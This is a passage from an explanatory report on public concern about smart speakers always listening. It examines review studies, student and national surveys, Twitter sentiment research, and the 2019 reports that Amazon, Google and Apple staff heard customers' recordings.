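extra rise for the Echo = (Echo share after − Echo share before) − (Home share after − Home share before)

Google launched the Home in October 2016, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's hockey-puck sized smart speaker was its top seller this holiday*, which leaves at most three months of reviews for the "before" term. The comparison would also have missed any worry the case caused about smart speakers in general, because such worry would have raised both shares.

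The two products' reviews also come from different shops. Amazon's website supplied 93% of the negative Echo reviews and none of the Google Home reviews. Fruchter and Liccardi found that Amazon's customers used privacy words more often than Best Buy's did when reviewing the same device. At Best Buy, the main shop in the sample that sold both, 5% of the Echo reviews were negative, compared with 10% for the Google Home. In the whole collection, the Echo had the higher share, 15% compared with 11%. The apparent difference between Amazon's speaker and Google's may therefore partly be a difference between the two shops' customers.

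*What's up with Privacy?* offers two other reasons why the Echo might attract more concern. It had been on sale for longer, and people who already used Google's email and phones might be comfortable with its speaker. The researchers present the second reason as speculation and did not test it.

The MIT study provides some evidence against a large effect. Its reviews run to the start of 2018 and so cover the full year after the story broke. Fruchter and Liccardi write that outside news reports prompted the worries they read about only "in a few select instances". Reviewers don't always explain where a worry came from, and somebody who read about the case might later write only that the Echo was creepy. But if the case had alarmed a large share of customers, more of them would probably have mentioned it.

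The Arizona researchers collected the date and text of every review, so they could have compared the weekly share of privacy mentions just before and just after 27 December. They could also have counted how many of the later reviews referred to courts, police or a murder. The case probably gave some worried customers a new argument and may have worried a few others, but the plot cannot show a larger effect.

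### Telling students that the Echo always listens

The paper also includes a survey meant to measure directly whether learning about the microphone makes people more worried. The respondents were 51 undergraduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Of these, 45 were men and 6 were women, 49 were aged 18 to 20, and all but one were using an Echo at home.

The paper's summary states that 68.63% of them worried about hackers. The main text gives 68.63% as the share with any privacy concern and puts hacking at 16%. The main text is almost certainly right, because converting its percentages into numbers of students gives a total that fits:

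| Concern | Share | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 16% | 8 |
| Collection of personal information | 16% | 8 |
| Recording of private conversations | 12% | 6 |
| Listening "24/7" | 10% | 5 |
| Respect for privacy | 6% | 3 |
| Where the company stores data | 6% | 3 |
| Creepiness | 4% | 2 |
| Total | | 35 |

Thirty-five out of 51 is 68.63%, so anyone who quotes the summary makes worries about hacking look more than four times as common as they were.

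At most 11 of the students, or 22%, named constant listening or the recording of private conversations. One student in the "creepiness" category wrote, "I do not like the fact that it can be used as evidence", which sounds like a reference to the Arkansas case. About two-thirds of the students named a concern when the survey asked for one, so the rarity of the subject in reviews doesn't show that most owners have no concerns.

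For the before-and-after test, students rated their concern from 1 to 5, said whether they knew the device was always on and listening, and then rated their concern again. Ten of them (19.6%) had not known. About half of those ten gave a higher rating the second time, with changes such as 1 to 3 and 2 to 5. The paper reports no average scores, and does not mention whether any of the rest of the ten lowered their rating or whether the ratings of the 41 students who already knew changed.

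The claim in the paper's summary that students grew more concerned once they learned of the constant listening thus rests on about five people. Even if the ten had been a random sample of owners who didn't know, which they weren't, five out of ten would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from 19% to 81%. A group of mostly male science students at one university also can't show how older people, women or people who refuse to own a smart speaker would react.

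The design could also have pushed the second rating up. Repeating a question right after alarming news suggests to respondents that their answer should change, and no comparison group answered twice without the news. A question about muting the microphone also came before the repeated question about concern. Twelve students hadn't known they could mute it, and according to the paper, those whose ratings rose hadn't known either.

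The paper describes the feature in one place as listening continuously for the trigger phrase and in another as "always on and listening", but it doesn't reproduce the sentence that the students read. If they saw only the shorter description, some may have thought that the Echo records everything and raised their rating because of that mistake.

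## The 2019 reports of staff listening, and the response in tweets and reviews

Between April and July 2019, journalists reported that people working for Amazon, Google and Apple were listening to some of their customers' recordings. This gave owners a firmer reason to worry than the Arkansas murder case had. None of the reports showed a device recording all day, but some recordings had started by accident, so strangers had heard people who thought they were in private. On Twitter, bad news about privacy brought more tweets and more negative ones. Studies of reviews from these years found little sign of the news, partly because they were poorly suited to detecting it.

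### Who heard the recordings

Bloomberg's *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa*, published on 10 April 2019, described a team of contractors and full-time employees in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. The team numbered thousands, according to Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* Its members transcribed recordings, added notes on what the customer meant and fed the results back into the software. Much of the work was dull. One worker in Boston marked recordings that contained "Taylor Swift" as references to the singer, according to Oman Observer's *Listening in?* (2019).

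Two workers told Bloomberg that each person reviewed as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, or about one every 32 seconds. Amazon described the reviewed clips as "an extremely small sample". That could be true even if the number of clips was large. If a thousand people each reviewed 500 clips a day, they would get through half a million a day.

The team sometimes heard a woman singing in the shower, or a child screaming for help. According to Truthdig's *Is Your Smart Speaker Listening In on You?*, workers who asked for guidance on such cases were told that it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere. Two of the listeners said that users often asked, "Alexa, is someone else listening to us?"

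Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Amazon listens in to Alexa recordings to "improve the customer experience"* (2019) noted that the recordings came with the customer's first name, an account number and the device's serial number, but not the customer's full name. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that some of the team could also see customers' geographic coordinates. They could find a home address by typing the coordinates into mapping software, according to the extract in Price (2019), *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa*, a news digest that reuses Bloomberg's headline.

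The Flemish public broadcaster reported the Google story in July. For VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, a man who worked for a Google subcontractor showed the system he used to reporters, who listened to more than 1,000 recordings from Google Home speakers and the Google Assistant phone app. Thousands of people around the world used the system, including about a dozen who worked on recordings in Dutch. One contractor transcribed around 1,000 clips a week, according to Fox News' *Tech giant's smart speakers eavesdrop on private conversations, investigation finds* (2019). Google said its language experts heard about 0.2% of all audio fragments.

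Google had replaced users' names with serial numbers, but the reporters could still find some speakers from the addresses and other details they mentioned. When the reporters played the recordings back, one couple recognised their son and grandchild. The contractors also had to look up the spelling of unfamiliar names on Google or Facebook, which often revealed who was speaking.

In 153 of the recordings, nobody had clearly said "Okay Google". That is roughly 15%, and it would be easy to mistake for the speaker's error rate. But the reporters heard only recordings that had reached the contractors, and VRT NWS explains that Google sent out commands its software had trouble analysing. A scrap of a family row is more likely to cause trouble than "set a timer for ten minutes". Suppose that only 2% of all recordings were accidental, but that these were nine times as likely as the others to reach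 a contractor. The contractors would then find that accidental recordings made up

(0.02 × 9) ÷ (0.02 × 9 + 0.98) = 15.5%

of what they heard. The 2% and the nine are invented. Some of the 153 may also have come from phones, where pressing the wrong button can start a recording. The figure does show that staff heard accidental recordings regularly, which is what mattered most to the people in them.

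On 26 July, the *Guardian* published an anonymous whistleblower's account of Apple contractors listening to Siri recordings. The contractors graded how well Siri had answered, and many of the recordings had started by accident. They overheard medical information, drug deals and couples having sex, according to Silicon Republic. Slashdot's *Apple Contractors 'Regularly Hear Confidential Details' on Siri Recordings, Report Says* (2019) gives Apple's reply that contractors heard less than 1% of daily Siri activations, usually only a few seconds of each, and that it did not associate them with the user's Apple ID. However, Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019) pointed out that some recordings came with contacts, locations or app data. Siri also runs on phones, so this story was only partly about smart speakers.

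### What the companies changed

All three companies had people listen to recordings because someone has to correct the software's mistakes, particularly when the speaker has an unfamiliar accent. Contractors also tried to work out which words or noises had caused accidental activations, so that engineers could prevent them. But Google hadn't mentioned staff listening in its terms and conditions, according to VRT NWS, and a Dutch promotional video had assured viewers that Google wasn't eavesdropping on them.

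| Company | Share that staff heard, by the company's account | First response | Default by the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "An extremely small sample" | Offered an opt-out | Staff may listen unless the customer objects |
| Google | About 0.2% of audio fragments | Suspended the practice in Europe | Staff may listen only if the customer agrees |
| Apple | Under 1% of daily Siri activations | Suspended the practice | Employees, but no contractors, may listen if the customer agrees |

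Google at first treated the leak as the problem, promising to "prevent misconduct like this from happening again", as quoted by Search Engine Land. By September it had also announced the setting that makes its speakers less sensitive to sounds resembling the wake word, and said it would delete data older than a few months, Fortune (2019) reported.

Apple went furthest. It suspended the grading at the start of August and promised to delete recordings Siri had made by accident, according to Consumer Reports (2019). On 28 August it apologised for not "fully living up to our high ideals" and stopped keeping Siri recordings by default. Reisinger (2019), in *Apple Opts Out of Saving Siri Recordings by Default*, thought Apple was turning another controversy into a marketing moment, which is fair, though the change was real.

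Amazon continued to have staff listen to recordings by default but let customers opt out. Dave Limp, who ran its devices business, told the German news agency dpa that rivals who asked for permission first had either "figured out some computer science that we haven't yet" or would improve more slowly.

The default matters because few owners change their settings. A Carnegie Mellon project cites a survey in which 27% of users didn't know they could delete their device's history and only 11% had ever done so. The project also included a test of the controls in February 2020. Reaching the relevant Alexa setting from the phone's home screen took seven steps, compared with six for Google and five for Siri. Alexa gave no useful answer when asked whether Amazon let employees listen. This was one person's test on a few devices, but it suggests that an opt-out would be used mainly by customers who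 had read the news and gone looking for it.

Most of these changes dealt with who could hear a recording after the device had made it. The microphones stayed on as before. Only Google's new setting could reduce the number of accidental recordings, and then only in households that used it. A customer who disliked having a live microphone in the kitchen had as much reason to write a review in 2020 as in 2018. (Lawsuits over the recordings followed as well.)

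### Searches before and after April

A Carnegie Mellon chart of American Google searches for "Alexa privacy" from January 2017 to December 2019 provides a baseline for judging whether the disclosures raised concern. Searches were already increasing before the disclosures, and they peaked in April 2019, the month of the Bloomberg report.

The timing fits much better than it did in the Arkansas case, because Christmas can't explain a peak in April. But Google scales such charts so that the busiest month scores 100, so the chart doesn't show how many people searched. Some searchers were presumably alarmed, while others may have been curious or looking for the opt-out.

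### What happened on Twitter

For *Voice-activated personal assistants and privacy concerns*, Alzate, Arce Urriza and Cortiñas (2023) collected 441,427 tweets that mentioned Alexa, Google Assistant or Siri between 1 July 2019 and 30 June 2021, or about 600 a day. They compared the number and tone of the tweets with press coverage of privacy over the same period.

They measured tone with two programs that look words up in a dictionary. LIWC reports what percentage of the words in a text fall into categories such as negative emotion. VADER gives each emotional word a positive or negative score, adjusts for things like "not" and capital letters, and adds the scores up. It then squeezes the total S into the range from −1 to 1:

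tone = S ÷ √(S² + 15)

Negative news about privacy increased both the number of tweets and their negativity, while positive news increased only the number. Tweets about privacy were more negative than tweets about the assistants in general, and the gap widened over the two years as general tweets became more positive and privacy tweets more negative. The paper's summary gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so we can't tell from it how much more negative tweets became after a bad story.

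Good news also leads people to tweet about privacy, so a jump in the number of privacy tweets doesn't by itself show a jump in worry. The tone of the tweets also has to change, as it did after bad news.

Part of that change may come from repeated headlines, however. Newspapers post their own stories on Twitter and readers share the headlines, often without comment. Every tweet that repeats a headline about a "scandal" contains a negative word, whatever the person who shared it felt. Headlines can also be more alarming than the articles. *Yes, Humans Behind Alexa and Other Voice Assistants are Listening* (2019), a trade press piece, praised Bloomberg's article as well researched but called its headline clickbait. VRT NWS put "eavesdropping" in its headline but acknowledged in the article that Google "does not eavesdrop directly".

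The opposite error is just as likely. "Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa" alarmed plenty of people, but a dictionary would probably score it as neutral because it contains no obviously negative word. Sarcasm can cause a larger error, as in this invented tweet, "Love this. Amazon staff heard me sing in the shower. Great." If "love" and "great" score 3 points each and the other words score 0, S is 6 and the tone is 6 ÷ √51 = 0.84, close to the maximum. A program like this can still detect a change if it makes the same mistakes every month, but a big story brings new words and jokes, which may change the mistakes.

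### A series that starts too late

The first tweets in the collection date from nearly twelve weeks after Bloomberg's report on Amazon. The collection covers less than two weeks before the Google story and 25 days before the Apple one, and all of those tweets come from people who could already have read about Alexa. Alzate and colleagues can therefore compare tweets from before and after a later story, but they have no baseline from before the first disclosure. If tweets had become much more hostile in April 2019 and stayed that way, their data would start at the higher level and would not show the increase.

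The two-year trend in privacy talk also has more than one possible explanation. People may have grown angrier, or the mildly interested may have stopped tweeting about privacy once the story was old, leaving the committed critics. Suppose 1,000 people tweet about the subject in one month of 2019, and 400 of them (40%) are angry. Two years later, only 300 people tweet about it in a month, and 150 of them (50%) are angry. The average tone is worse, although the number of angry people has fallen by more than half.

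The story may have lost its novelty. Wald, Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *What does the news say about Siri, Alexa, and co.?*, studied 2,059 Dutch news items about voice assistants from 2011 to 2022 and found that coverage peaked in 2019 and then declined. Dutch newspapers are an imperfect guide to what Twitter users were reading, but the big disclosures were international news, and one of them was about Dutch recordings.

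General talk about the assistants may have become more positive for reasons unrelated to privacy. More than half of the period falls in the pandemic, when people spent more time at home with their speakers. Better products could also have helped. The widening gap at least shows that an overall sentiment score is a poor measure of worry about listening, since the two moved in opposite directions.

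### Replies from people who would not buy

In *Hey Google*, Riddell and Fenner (2021) read tweets responding to news stories about the privacy of these devices. They used open coding, in which researchers draw up categories as they read instead of starting with a fixed list. Having a person read the tweets avoids some of the trouble with sarcasm, because a person can usually tell when "great" means the opposite. The reaction was strongly negative, and users concluded that their privacy was too important to buy a voice assistant for their home.

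Product reviews leave these people out, and here they gave their reasons in public and without an interviewer's prompting.

People who are content with a speaker have little reason to reply to a story about its privacy problems, so the replies can show what objectors think but not how many there are. We also don't know what the users did next. Someone who tweeted that they would never own an Echo may have had no plans to buy one, or may have got one later.

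### Few mentions in reviews

In a paper published in 2022, two researchers at universities in Rome looked for mentions of privacy in more than 4,500 Amazon reviews of Echo devices. They found that the share mentioning it was "largely below 3%", or fewer than about 140 reviews. Sentiment towards privacy was positive on average, though a significant fraction of the mentions were negative. The negative mentions did not affect sentiment towards the product, which stayed positive.

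The researchers took this to mean that owners are mostly oblivious to privacy. The reviews aren't enough to support that conclusion, because owners who don't mention privacy in a review may still name a concern when asked, as most of the Arizona students did.

The positive average is also hard to interpret. "I was worried about privacy but the mute button is great" would probably score as positive, and rightly, even though the reviewer had been worried. "It records my family" contains no emotional word and might score zero. Averages hide disagreement as well. If 70 reviews score 0.5 and 30 score −0.5, the average is 0.2, which suggests mild contentment that none of the reviews express.

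The lack of an effect on overall sentiment is nearly inevitable if "overall sentiment" means the average across all reviews. Suppose that 3% of reviews mention privacy and a third of those are negative, or 1% of the total. If privacy lowered each of those negative reviews' scores by a full point on a scale from −1 to 1, the average would fall by 0.01. The finding is more interesting if it holds within individual reviews, because that would mean customers who complain about privacy tend to like the speaker anyway. Fruchter and Liccardi had quoted several such customers.

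The Rome figure and the MIT study's 2.04% don't establish that nothing changed between 2017 and the early 2020s. The two teams selected relevant reviews differently, and an upper limit of 3% leaves room for a rise of almost half or for a fall. A sample of 4,500 reviews is also too small to detect a modest reaction to the news. If half of them dated from before April 2019 and half from after, and 2% of the first half mentioned privacy, the share in the second half would have to reach about 2.9% before statisticians would normally rule out chance.

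For *Do Sequels Outperform or Disappoint?*, Shim, Lo and Liew gathered a larger collection that spans the 2019 reports, with 56,274 Amazon reviews of the first three generations of the Echo from June 2015 to March 2021. They used a topic model and human judges to identify eleven topics in the reviews. These include sound, price, connectivity and companionship, but not privacy.

That suggests privacy was a minor subject, but the method would have made it look smaller than it was. The judges read sentences only from reviews that at least 100 shoppers had marked as helpful. The software also dropped every sentence of fewer than five words, so a review that read "Returned it. Always listening." would have been left out. Longer complaints about privacy could have ended up in the "none" category, which holds about a fifth of the negative sentences for the second-generation Echo, or up to 4,000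 by the paper's percentages.

Shim and colleagues also charted average sentiment by week. The second-generation Echo was on sale throughout the disclosures, and its average stayed within the neutral range, from −0.25 to 0.25, until about October 2019. It then became more erratic as Amazon released the next model and reviews of the old one became scarce. The tone and number of reviews changed around the product launches and sales events marked on the chart.

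A reaction to the staff-listening reports could be hiding in that chart. If the share of sentences about privacy had doubled from 2% to 4%, and each new one scored 0.9 lower than the sentence it replaced, the average would have dropped by

0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018

The neutral range alone is 0.5 wide. A doubling of concern would not have shown up in overall sentiment, so its steadiness through the summer of 2019 is weak evidence that customers were calm about privacy.

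### Why the news reaches Twitter first

Even with a perfect method, we should expect a smaller reaction in reviews than in tweets. Most people who review a speaker do so soon after they get it. Someone who bought an Echo in 2017 and read in 2019 that Amazon staff listened to recordings had probably already written any review they were going to write, but they could tweet about the news the same evening.

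Suppose 100,000 people own a speaker and another 5,000 buy one each month. One new buyer in fifty writes a review, and nobody reviews later. If a newspaper story then alarms a tenth of the existing owners, none of those 10,000 people will appear in that month's 100 reviews, because only new buyers write reviews.

Those new buyers also bought a speaker after the news came out, so either they hadn't heard it or it didn't put them off. Shoppers who were put off could reply angrily to a news story on Twitter, but they had no speaker to review.

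What prompts people to write also affects what they say. People replying to an article about eavesdropping already have the subject in mind, while a shop asks its customers what they think of the product. Sales influence who writes reviews, too. Amazon held its annual Prime Day sale in mid-July 2019, between the reports on Google and on Apple. Shim and colleagues found that the number of reviews tends to rise around Prime Day, so any reviews from worried owners would have appeared among many from sale shoppers.

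Limp told dpa that the news had stirred up journalists more than customers, who had gone on using Alexa. He may be right, and Amazon could see usage figures that outsiders couldn't, but he was not a neutral observer. Continued use is also weak evidence that customers weren't worried. The reviewer who wrote "Let em spy" in the MIT collection had kept using Alexa too, and usage figures leave out the people who told Riddell and Fenner's newspapers that they would never buy one.

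## Surveys of owners and non-owners, 2018 to 2026

Pollsters can estimate how many people object to smart speakers, which tweets can't show. They also get answers from owners who would never have raised the subject. In the most useful American series, about half of owners said it bothered them that their speaker was always listening, whereas only about one review in fifty in the MIT collection contained a word from the privacy and security list. Worry in the American series rose between 2017 and 2020 and had eased by 2022. There seems to be no comparable figure for later years.

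### One question in four surveys

NPR, the American public radio network, ran the series with the pollster Edison Research. They asked owners whether they agreed that "it bothers you that your smart speaker is always listening", and asked non-owners whether this concern was a reason for not owning one. The figures come from National Public Media's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2019*, *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2020* and *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2022*. The 2022 report also gives the owners' result for 2017.

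| Survey dates | Owners who agreed | Non-owners who gave it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2017 | 38% | No figure for all non-owners |
| 6–14 May 2019 | 51% of 812 | 58% of 829 |
| 31 March–1 April 2020 | 52% of 815 | 66% of 845 |
| 28 February–18 April 2022 | 47% of 1,190 | 51% of 1,144 |

The owners' figure rose by 13 points between 2017 and May 2019. The 2019 survey began less than four weeks after Bloomberg reported that Amazon staff were listening to recordings. That news may have contributed, but many other things could also have raised the figure over two years. The reports about Google and Apple appeared that summer, after the survey. By spring 2020 the owners' figure had hardly changed, while the non-owners' figure had risen by eight points, more than chance would normally produce.

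People who buy a speaker move from the non-owner group to the owner group, which can change both groups' percentages even if nobody changes their mind. Between the 2019 and 2020 reports, ownership rose from 21% to 24% of adults. So of every 100 adults, 79 had no speaker at first, and about 46 of them gave listening as a reason. Even if the three who then bought one all came from the other 33, the share among the remaining non-owners would have risen only to 46 ÷ 76, or about 60%. It reached 66%, so most of the rise probably came from people who hadn't given that reason a year earlier.

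The fall after 2020 passes the same check. By 2022, 35% of adults owned a speaker. Even if all 11 new owners in every 100 adults had once given listening as a reason, the share among the remaining non-owners would have been

(50 − 11) ÷ 65 = 60%

Only 51% gave this reason. Some people had evidently stopped minding the microphone, or at least no longer saw it as a reason to avoid voice assistants. The owners' figure also fell, from 52% to 47%, but that drop is only just larger than chance would normally produce.

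Media Confidential's *Smart Speaker Users Still Have Privacy Concerns* (2022) correctly called the change from 38% to 47% over the five years "a considerable rise", but the whole rise had happened by 2019. Comparing only the first and last surveys doesn't show this.

The two columns also don't measure quite the same thing. MediaPost's *Smart Speaker Owners Worry About Too Much Listening* reported the 2019 result as 58% of non-owners who "also would be bothered". But a person could dislike the microphone and still have decided not to buy a speaker only because of the price, so the non-owners' figure may understate how many of them disliked the microphone.

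In the 2019 report, the share of non-owners interested in buying a speaker who were held back by worries about listening rose from 36% in 2017 to 55% in 2019. This group was only a fifth of non-owners, or about 166 respondents in 2019, so the 36% can't be used to fill the gap in the table. The rise is still informative because these people were the closest to buying a speaker and perhaps reviewing it.

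### Voicebot's steeper rise

Voicebot, a website about voice technology, surveyed American adults nationally and published the results in *Privacy Concerns Rise Significantly as 1-in-3 Consumers Cite it as Reason*. Respondents could choose several reasons for not having a smart speaker. The share who chose "I am concerned the device will record what I'm saying" rose from 16% in 2018 to 23% in 2019 and 33% in 2020.

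Voicebot also asked adults in general, including owners, how concerned they were about privacy. In January 2019, 46% were moderately or very concerned, and a year later 53% were. If each survey had about a thousand respondents, a rise of that size would rarely happen by chance.

The article attributes the change to the 2019 reports of staff listening. The timing fits the rise in general concern, but it fits the rise in fear of being recorded less well. Seven points of that 17-point rise had already appeared in Voicebot's January 2019 survey, three months before the first report. Whatever caused that early increase may have continued, so the reports may not explain all of the remaining ten points.

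Both figures concern reasons for not owning a speaker, but Voicebot's 33% is half of the 66% that NPR and Edison found a few months later. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap. People who pick reasons from a list tend to leave out some that they would accept if asked about each one separately. "Record what I'm saying" is also a stronger claim than "always listening".

It is also unclear whether the 33% is a share of all adults or only of those without a speaker. Voicebot calls the respondents "U.S. adults", but the question makes sense only for non-owners. If the base was all adults and 24% of them owned a speaker, then 43% of non-owners (33 ÷ 76) gave this reason. This uncertainty affects the trend less than the level, as long as Voicebot used the same base each year.

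The reported level of concern also depends on how worried people must be to be counted. WARC, a marketing research service, reported from Voicebot's data that 66.8% of people had some concern about smart speaker privacy but only 26% were "very concerned".

### Signs of a fall after 2020

Surveys by Hub Entertainment Research support the fall that NPR and Edison found. Hub surveyed 2,500 Americans aged 16 to 74 in late 2021 and compared the results with those of its 2019 survey. The share of regular voice-command users who were very concerned about devices listening without being asked dropped from 46% to 38%, according to The Streaming Advisor's *Voice Control Here To Stay*. Strong concern about data collection dropped from 48% to 39%.

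These percentages aren't directly comparable with NPR's, because Hub counted only people who were "very" concerned, and its regular users included people who talked to a phone, a television or a car. But each company found less worry about listening than it had found earlier.

People who don't want a smart speaker also seem to have become a little less worried about privacy. In Hub's 2019 survey, 66% of those who had no smart speaker and didn't intend to get one cited privacy as an important concern, according to MediaPost's *Privacy Concerns Hamper Smart Speaker Growth*. AList Daily reported that the figure was lower in 2021 but didn't say by how much.

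None of this explains why worry eased. The companies had changed some of their practices, many more people had lived with a speaker through the pandemic, and newspapers, at least in the Netherlands, were writing less about voice assistants. Any of these could have contributed.

### Figures that do not extend the series

Several other surveys produced percentages that look as if they belong in the same series. They asked about different things.

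The Pew Research Center found in June 2019 that 54% of smart speaker owners were very or somewhat concerned about how much personal data their speakers collected. NPR and Edison had found a similar figure, 51%, a month earlier, but Pew asked about personal data, so its figure may include owners who worried about records of their purchases and not about the microphone. A quarter of American adults had a speaker, so the concerned owners were 13% of all adults. Pew also reported that 49% of Americans thought it unacceptable for speaker makers to give recordings to the police for criminal investigations, while 25% thought it acceptable.

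CNET reported its early 2025 survey of more than 2,000 American adults under the headline "73% of Users Have Privacy Concerns". According to Best of AI's *Amazon Teases Big Alexa AI Upgrade Tomorrow* (2025), a summary of the article, the 73% were users of home voice assistants who had privacy concerns about adding more AI to them. Because the question was about a new product feature, the difference between this figure and the 47% from 2022 is not evidence of a surge in worry about listening. CNET published the results on 25 February, so they could not reflect the change that Amazon made to its privacy settings that March.

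A general question about privacy can greatly overstate the worry that voice assistants are always listening. The home warranty company AHS surveyed 1,006 homeowners and renters in December 2024, and its *Smart Home Trends Survey* (2025) reports that 57% worried about the privacy of smart-home data. Motherhood Moment's *House & Home* (2025), a blog post that appears to describe the same survey, reports that just over a third worried about devices recording without permission. Even that smaller group includes people who were thinking of a doorbell or a security camera.

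Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for the Pew report *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 35% owned a smart speaker. The share was 41% among people aged 30 to 49 and 24% among those aged 65 and over. It was 46% among people with higher incomes and 27% among those with lower incomes. About two-thirds of adults therefore still had no speaker to review, and they were more likely than owners to be 65 or over or to have lower incomes.

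(Parks Associates, a market research company, put ownership at half, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). It counted households with internet access instead of adults, and included smart displays.)

Gottfried and colleagues also found that roughly seven in ten Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. This prediction is about AI in general, so someone who has never thought about smart speakers could easily agree with it.

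The only 2026 figure on listening is about phones. Power Orlando's *70% of Americans think their phone is listening to their conversations* (2026), an article written for Vibe, an advertising company, gives the finding in its title. The figure doesn't measure whether they mind. Answers about phones are also a poor guide to answers about speakers. In the 2020 NPR survey, 57% of people who used voice commands on a phone said it bothered them that the phone was always listening, compared with 52% of speaker owners.

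Almost all of these numbers are American, so the rise and fall in worry may not have happened elsewhere. Academic research has a similar bias. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) covered 117 papers and found that privacy was the concern researchers studied most. Of the 85 papers with human participants, 94% drew them wholly or mostly from North America and Europe.

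### Why some people refuse

The 34 interviews in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, held in the summer of 2017, give some idea, as percentages don't, of why some people who dislike the microphone own a smart speaker and others don't. The researchers did not mention privacy when recruiting, to avoid attracting people with strong views on it. They chose non-users who had considered a smart speaker and decided against it, but left out those whose main reason was the price. Eight non-users turned it down over privacy, and another nine didn't think it would be useful enough.

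The eight who refused over privacy did not all believe that the speaker recorded everything. Two trusted the companies to record only commands but thought hackers might get in. Others expected the companies to change their terms later. One of them could have set up a network firewall to check what the speaker was sending, but decided the speaker wasn't worth the extra work and vigilance.

Another person felt they had no choice about having a phone but could avoid having a speaker: "I don't want another thing that could possibly violate my privacy." This is a good answer to the common argument that phones have microphones too, because it explains how someone can own a phone and refuse an Echo without being inconsistent.

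Some refusals were less firm. One non-user who had spoken passionately about privacy would perhaps accept a free speaker. Another might have changed their mind if a company had explained honestly what it did with the data. People like these could have become owners between 2020 and 2022 while still having doubts.

Lau and colleagues counted 11 of the 17 users as accepting a loss of privacy in return for convenience. Five others deliberately avoided thinking about it. The last said they had never thought of a smart speaker "as having anything to do with privacy" before the interview.

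### From worried owners to concern reviews

The gap between half of owners and about 2% of reviews looks like a contradiction, but the two figures fit together easily. In the simplest case, where worried owners are as likely as others to write a review and only they mention the worry,

concern share = share of owners who worry × share of worried reviewers who mention it

Suppose that half of owners worry and one worried owner in 25 mentions it when writing a review. The concern share is 50% × 1/25 = 2%. If only one in 50 mentions it the next year, the concern share falls to 50% × 1/50 = 1%, although half of owners still worry.

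The hypothetical rate of one in 25 is plausible. In 2017, listening bothered 38% of owners, and Fruchter and Liccardi flagged 2.04% of reviews. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about one bothered owner in 19 used a word from the dictionary. Given the dictionary's errors, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Reviewers may mention a worry less often but still have it, because they assume everybody knows about the microphone by now, write shorter reviews, or have a new fault to complain about. A big news story can prompt people to write down a worry they had all along.

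Reviews are also poorly suited to detecting changes as small as those surveys find. If the share of worried owners who mentioned the subject stayed at one in 25, the fall in the owners' figure from 52% to 47% would lower the concern share from 2.08% to 1.88%. Researchers would need about 37,000 reviews from each year before they could normally rule out chance. A change in the mention rate from one in 25 to one in 28 would produce about the same fall, and researchers could not tell the two causes apart from reviews, however many they had.

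### Why worried owners say nothing

Many people who worried about listening bought a speaker anyway. About half of owners told NPR and Edison that listening bothered them. WARC reported a similarly modest gap between owners and non-owners from Voicebot's data, in which 27.7% of non-owners and 21.9% of owners were "very concerned". Worried people's decisions not to buy can therefore explain the absence of the firmest objectors, such as the eight in the interviews, but they can't explain why owners are silent.

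Some of the other half are content because they trust the companies. In the National Public Media report for 2022, 58% of owners trusted the makers to keep their information secure. But 47% disliked the listening, so at least 5% of owners both trusted the companies and disliked the listening. Three of the users whom Lau and colleagues interviewed trusted the wake word because they had looked through their stored recordings, found only commands, and concluded that the speaker recorded nothing else. A non-user was less convinced, because the list of recordings might not show everything.

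For those who are uneasy, convenience is probably the main reason they keep the speaker and say little. In the same survey, 86% of owners agreed that smart speakers made life more convenient. Even if every owner who disagreed was also bothered by the listening, the overlap must be at least

86% + 47% − 100% = 33% of owners

So at least 33 of every 47 bothered owners, or 70%, thought the speaker made life more convenient. These owners could sincerely write five-star reviews about timers and music. Ofcom's *Smart speakers research*, based on discussions with British users, found the same mix of worry and approval. The users' main concerns were privacy and data use, and some felt uneasy about being listened to, but overall they viewed the speakers very positively.

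It is harder to tell whether these owners are happy with the bargain or have given up. The two users in the American interviews who had thought most about privacy were also the most resigned. Both had once made some effort to protect it, and one called the fight against convenient online services "just too much". They had accepted the loss of privacy long before they bought a speaker, so they had no particular reason to complain about it in a review.

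Pew's 2019 survey suggests that some speaker owners who put up with the current amount of data collection would refuse more. Pew asked one group of owners whether they would like their speaker to take more account of their interests, and 42% said yes. In another group, which was told that this might mean collecting more personal information, 33% said yes. The difference was only nine points, because most owners didn't want the feature even without that condition.

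The worry may also be too mild to come up unless somebody asks. Lau and colleagues had users keep a diary for a week, noting when they used the speaker and when they decided not to. Nobody recorded doing anything to protect their privacy. In interviews, six users described accidental activations, which they found funny. Eleven knew about the mute button, but only two had used it, and the one who used it most did so to stop a child from playing with the speaker.

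The survey wording may explain part of the gap between surveys and reviews. People tend to agree with statements in polls, and "it bothers you that your smart speaker is always listening" suggests both that the speaker is always listening and that this is bothersome. Some people who agreed may have been bothered mainly while they were answering. This affects the percentage who agreed more than the change over time, since NPR and Edison kept the wording the same.

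Some owners also don't complain about stored recordings in their reviews because they don't know the recordings exist. Malkin and colleagues found owners who were unaware of theirs.

People get used to having a microphone in the kitchen, which may help explain why survey figures fell after 2020. Habit is a weaker explanation for why reviews don't mention this worry, because most are written before owners have had time to get used to the device.

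## Accidental recordings in laboratory tests, complaints and lawsuits

About half of American smart speaker owners told pollsters that constant listening bothered them. To test whether the speakers record constantly, researchers have played them hundreds of hours of television and other speech. The speakers repeatedly activated and sent audio to the companies when nobody had said the wake word, usually for a few seconds. The researchers found none that recorded all day.

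Accidental recordings have also led to class actions, lawsuits in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Apple and Google agreed to pay tens of millions of dollars, while Amazon fought its case and has so far won most of it. We can't infer from these outcomes which company's speakers make more accidental recordings.

### Twelve television shows and seven speakers

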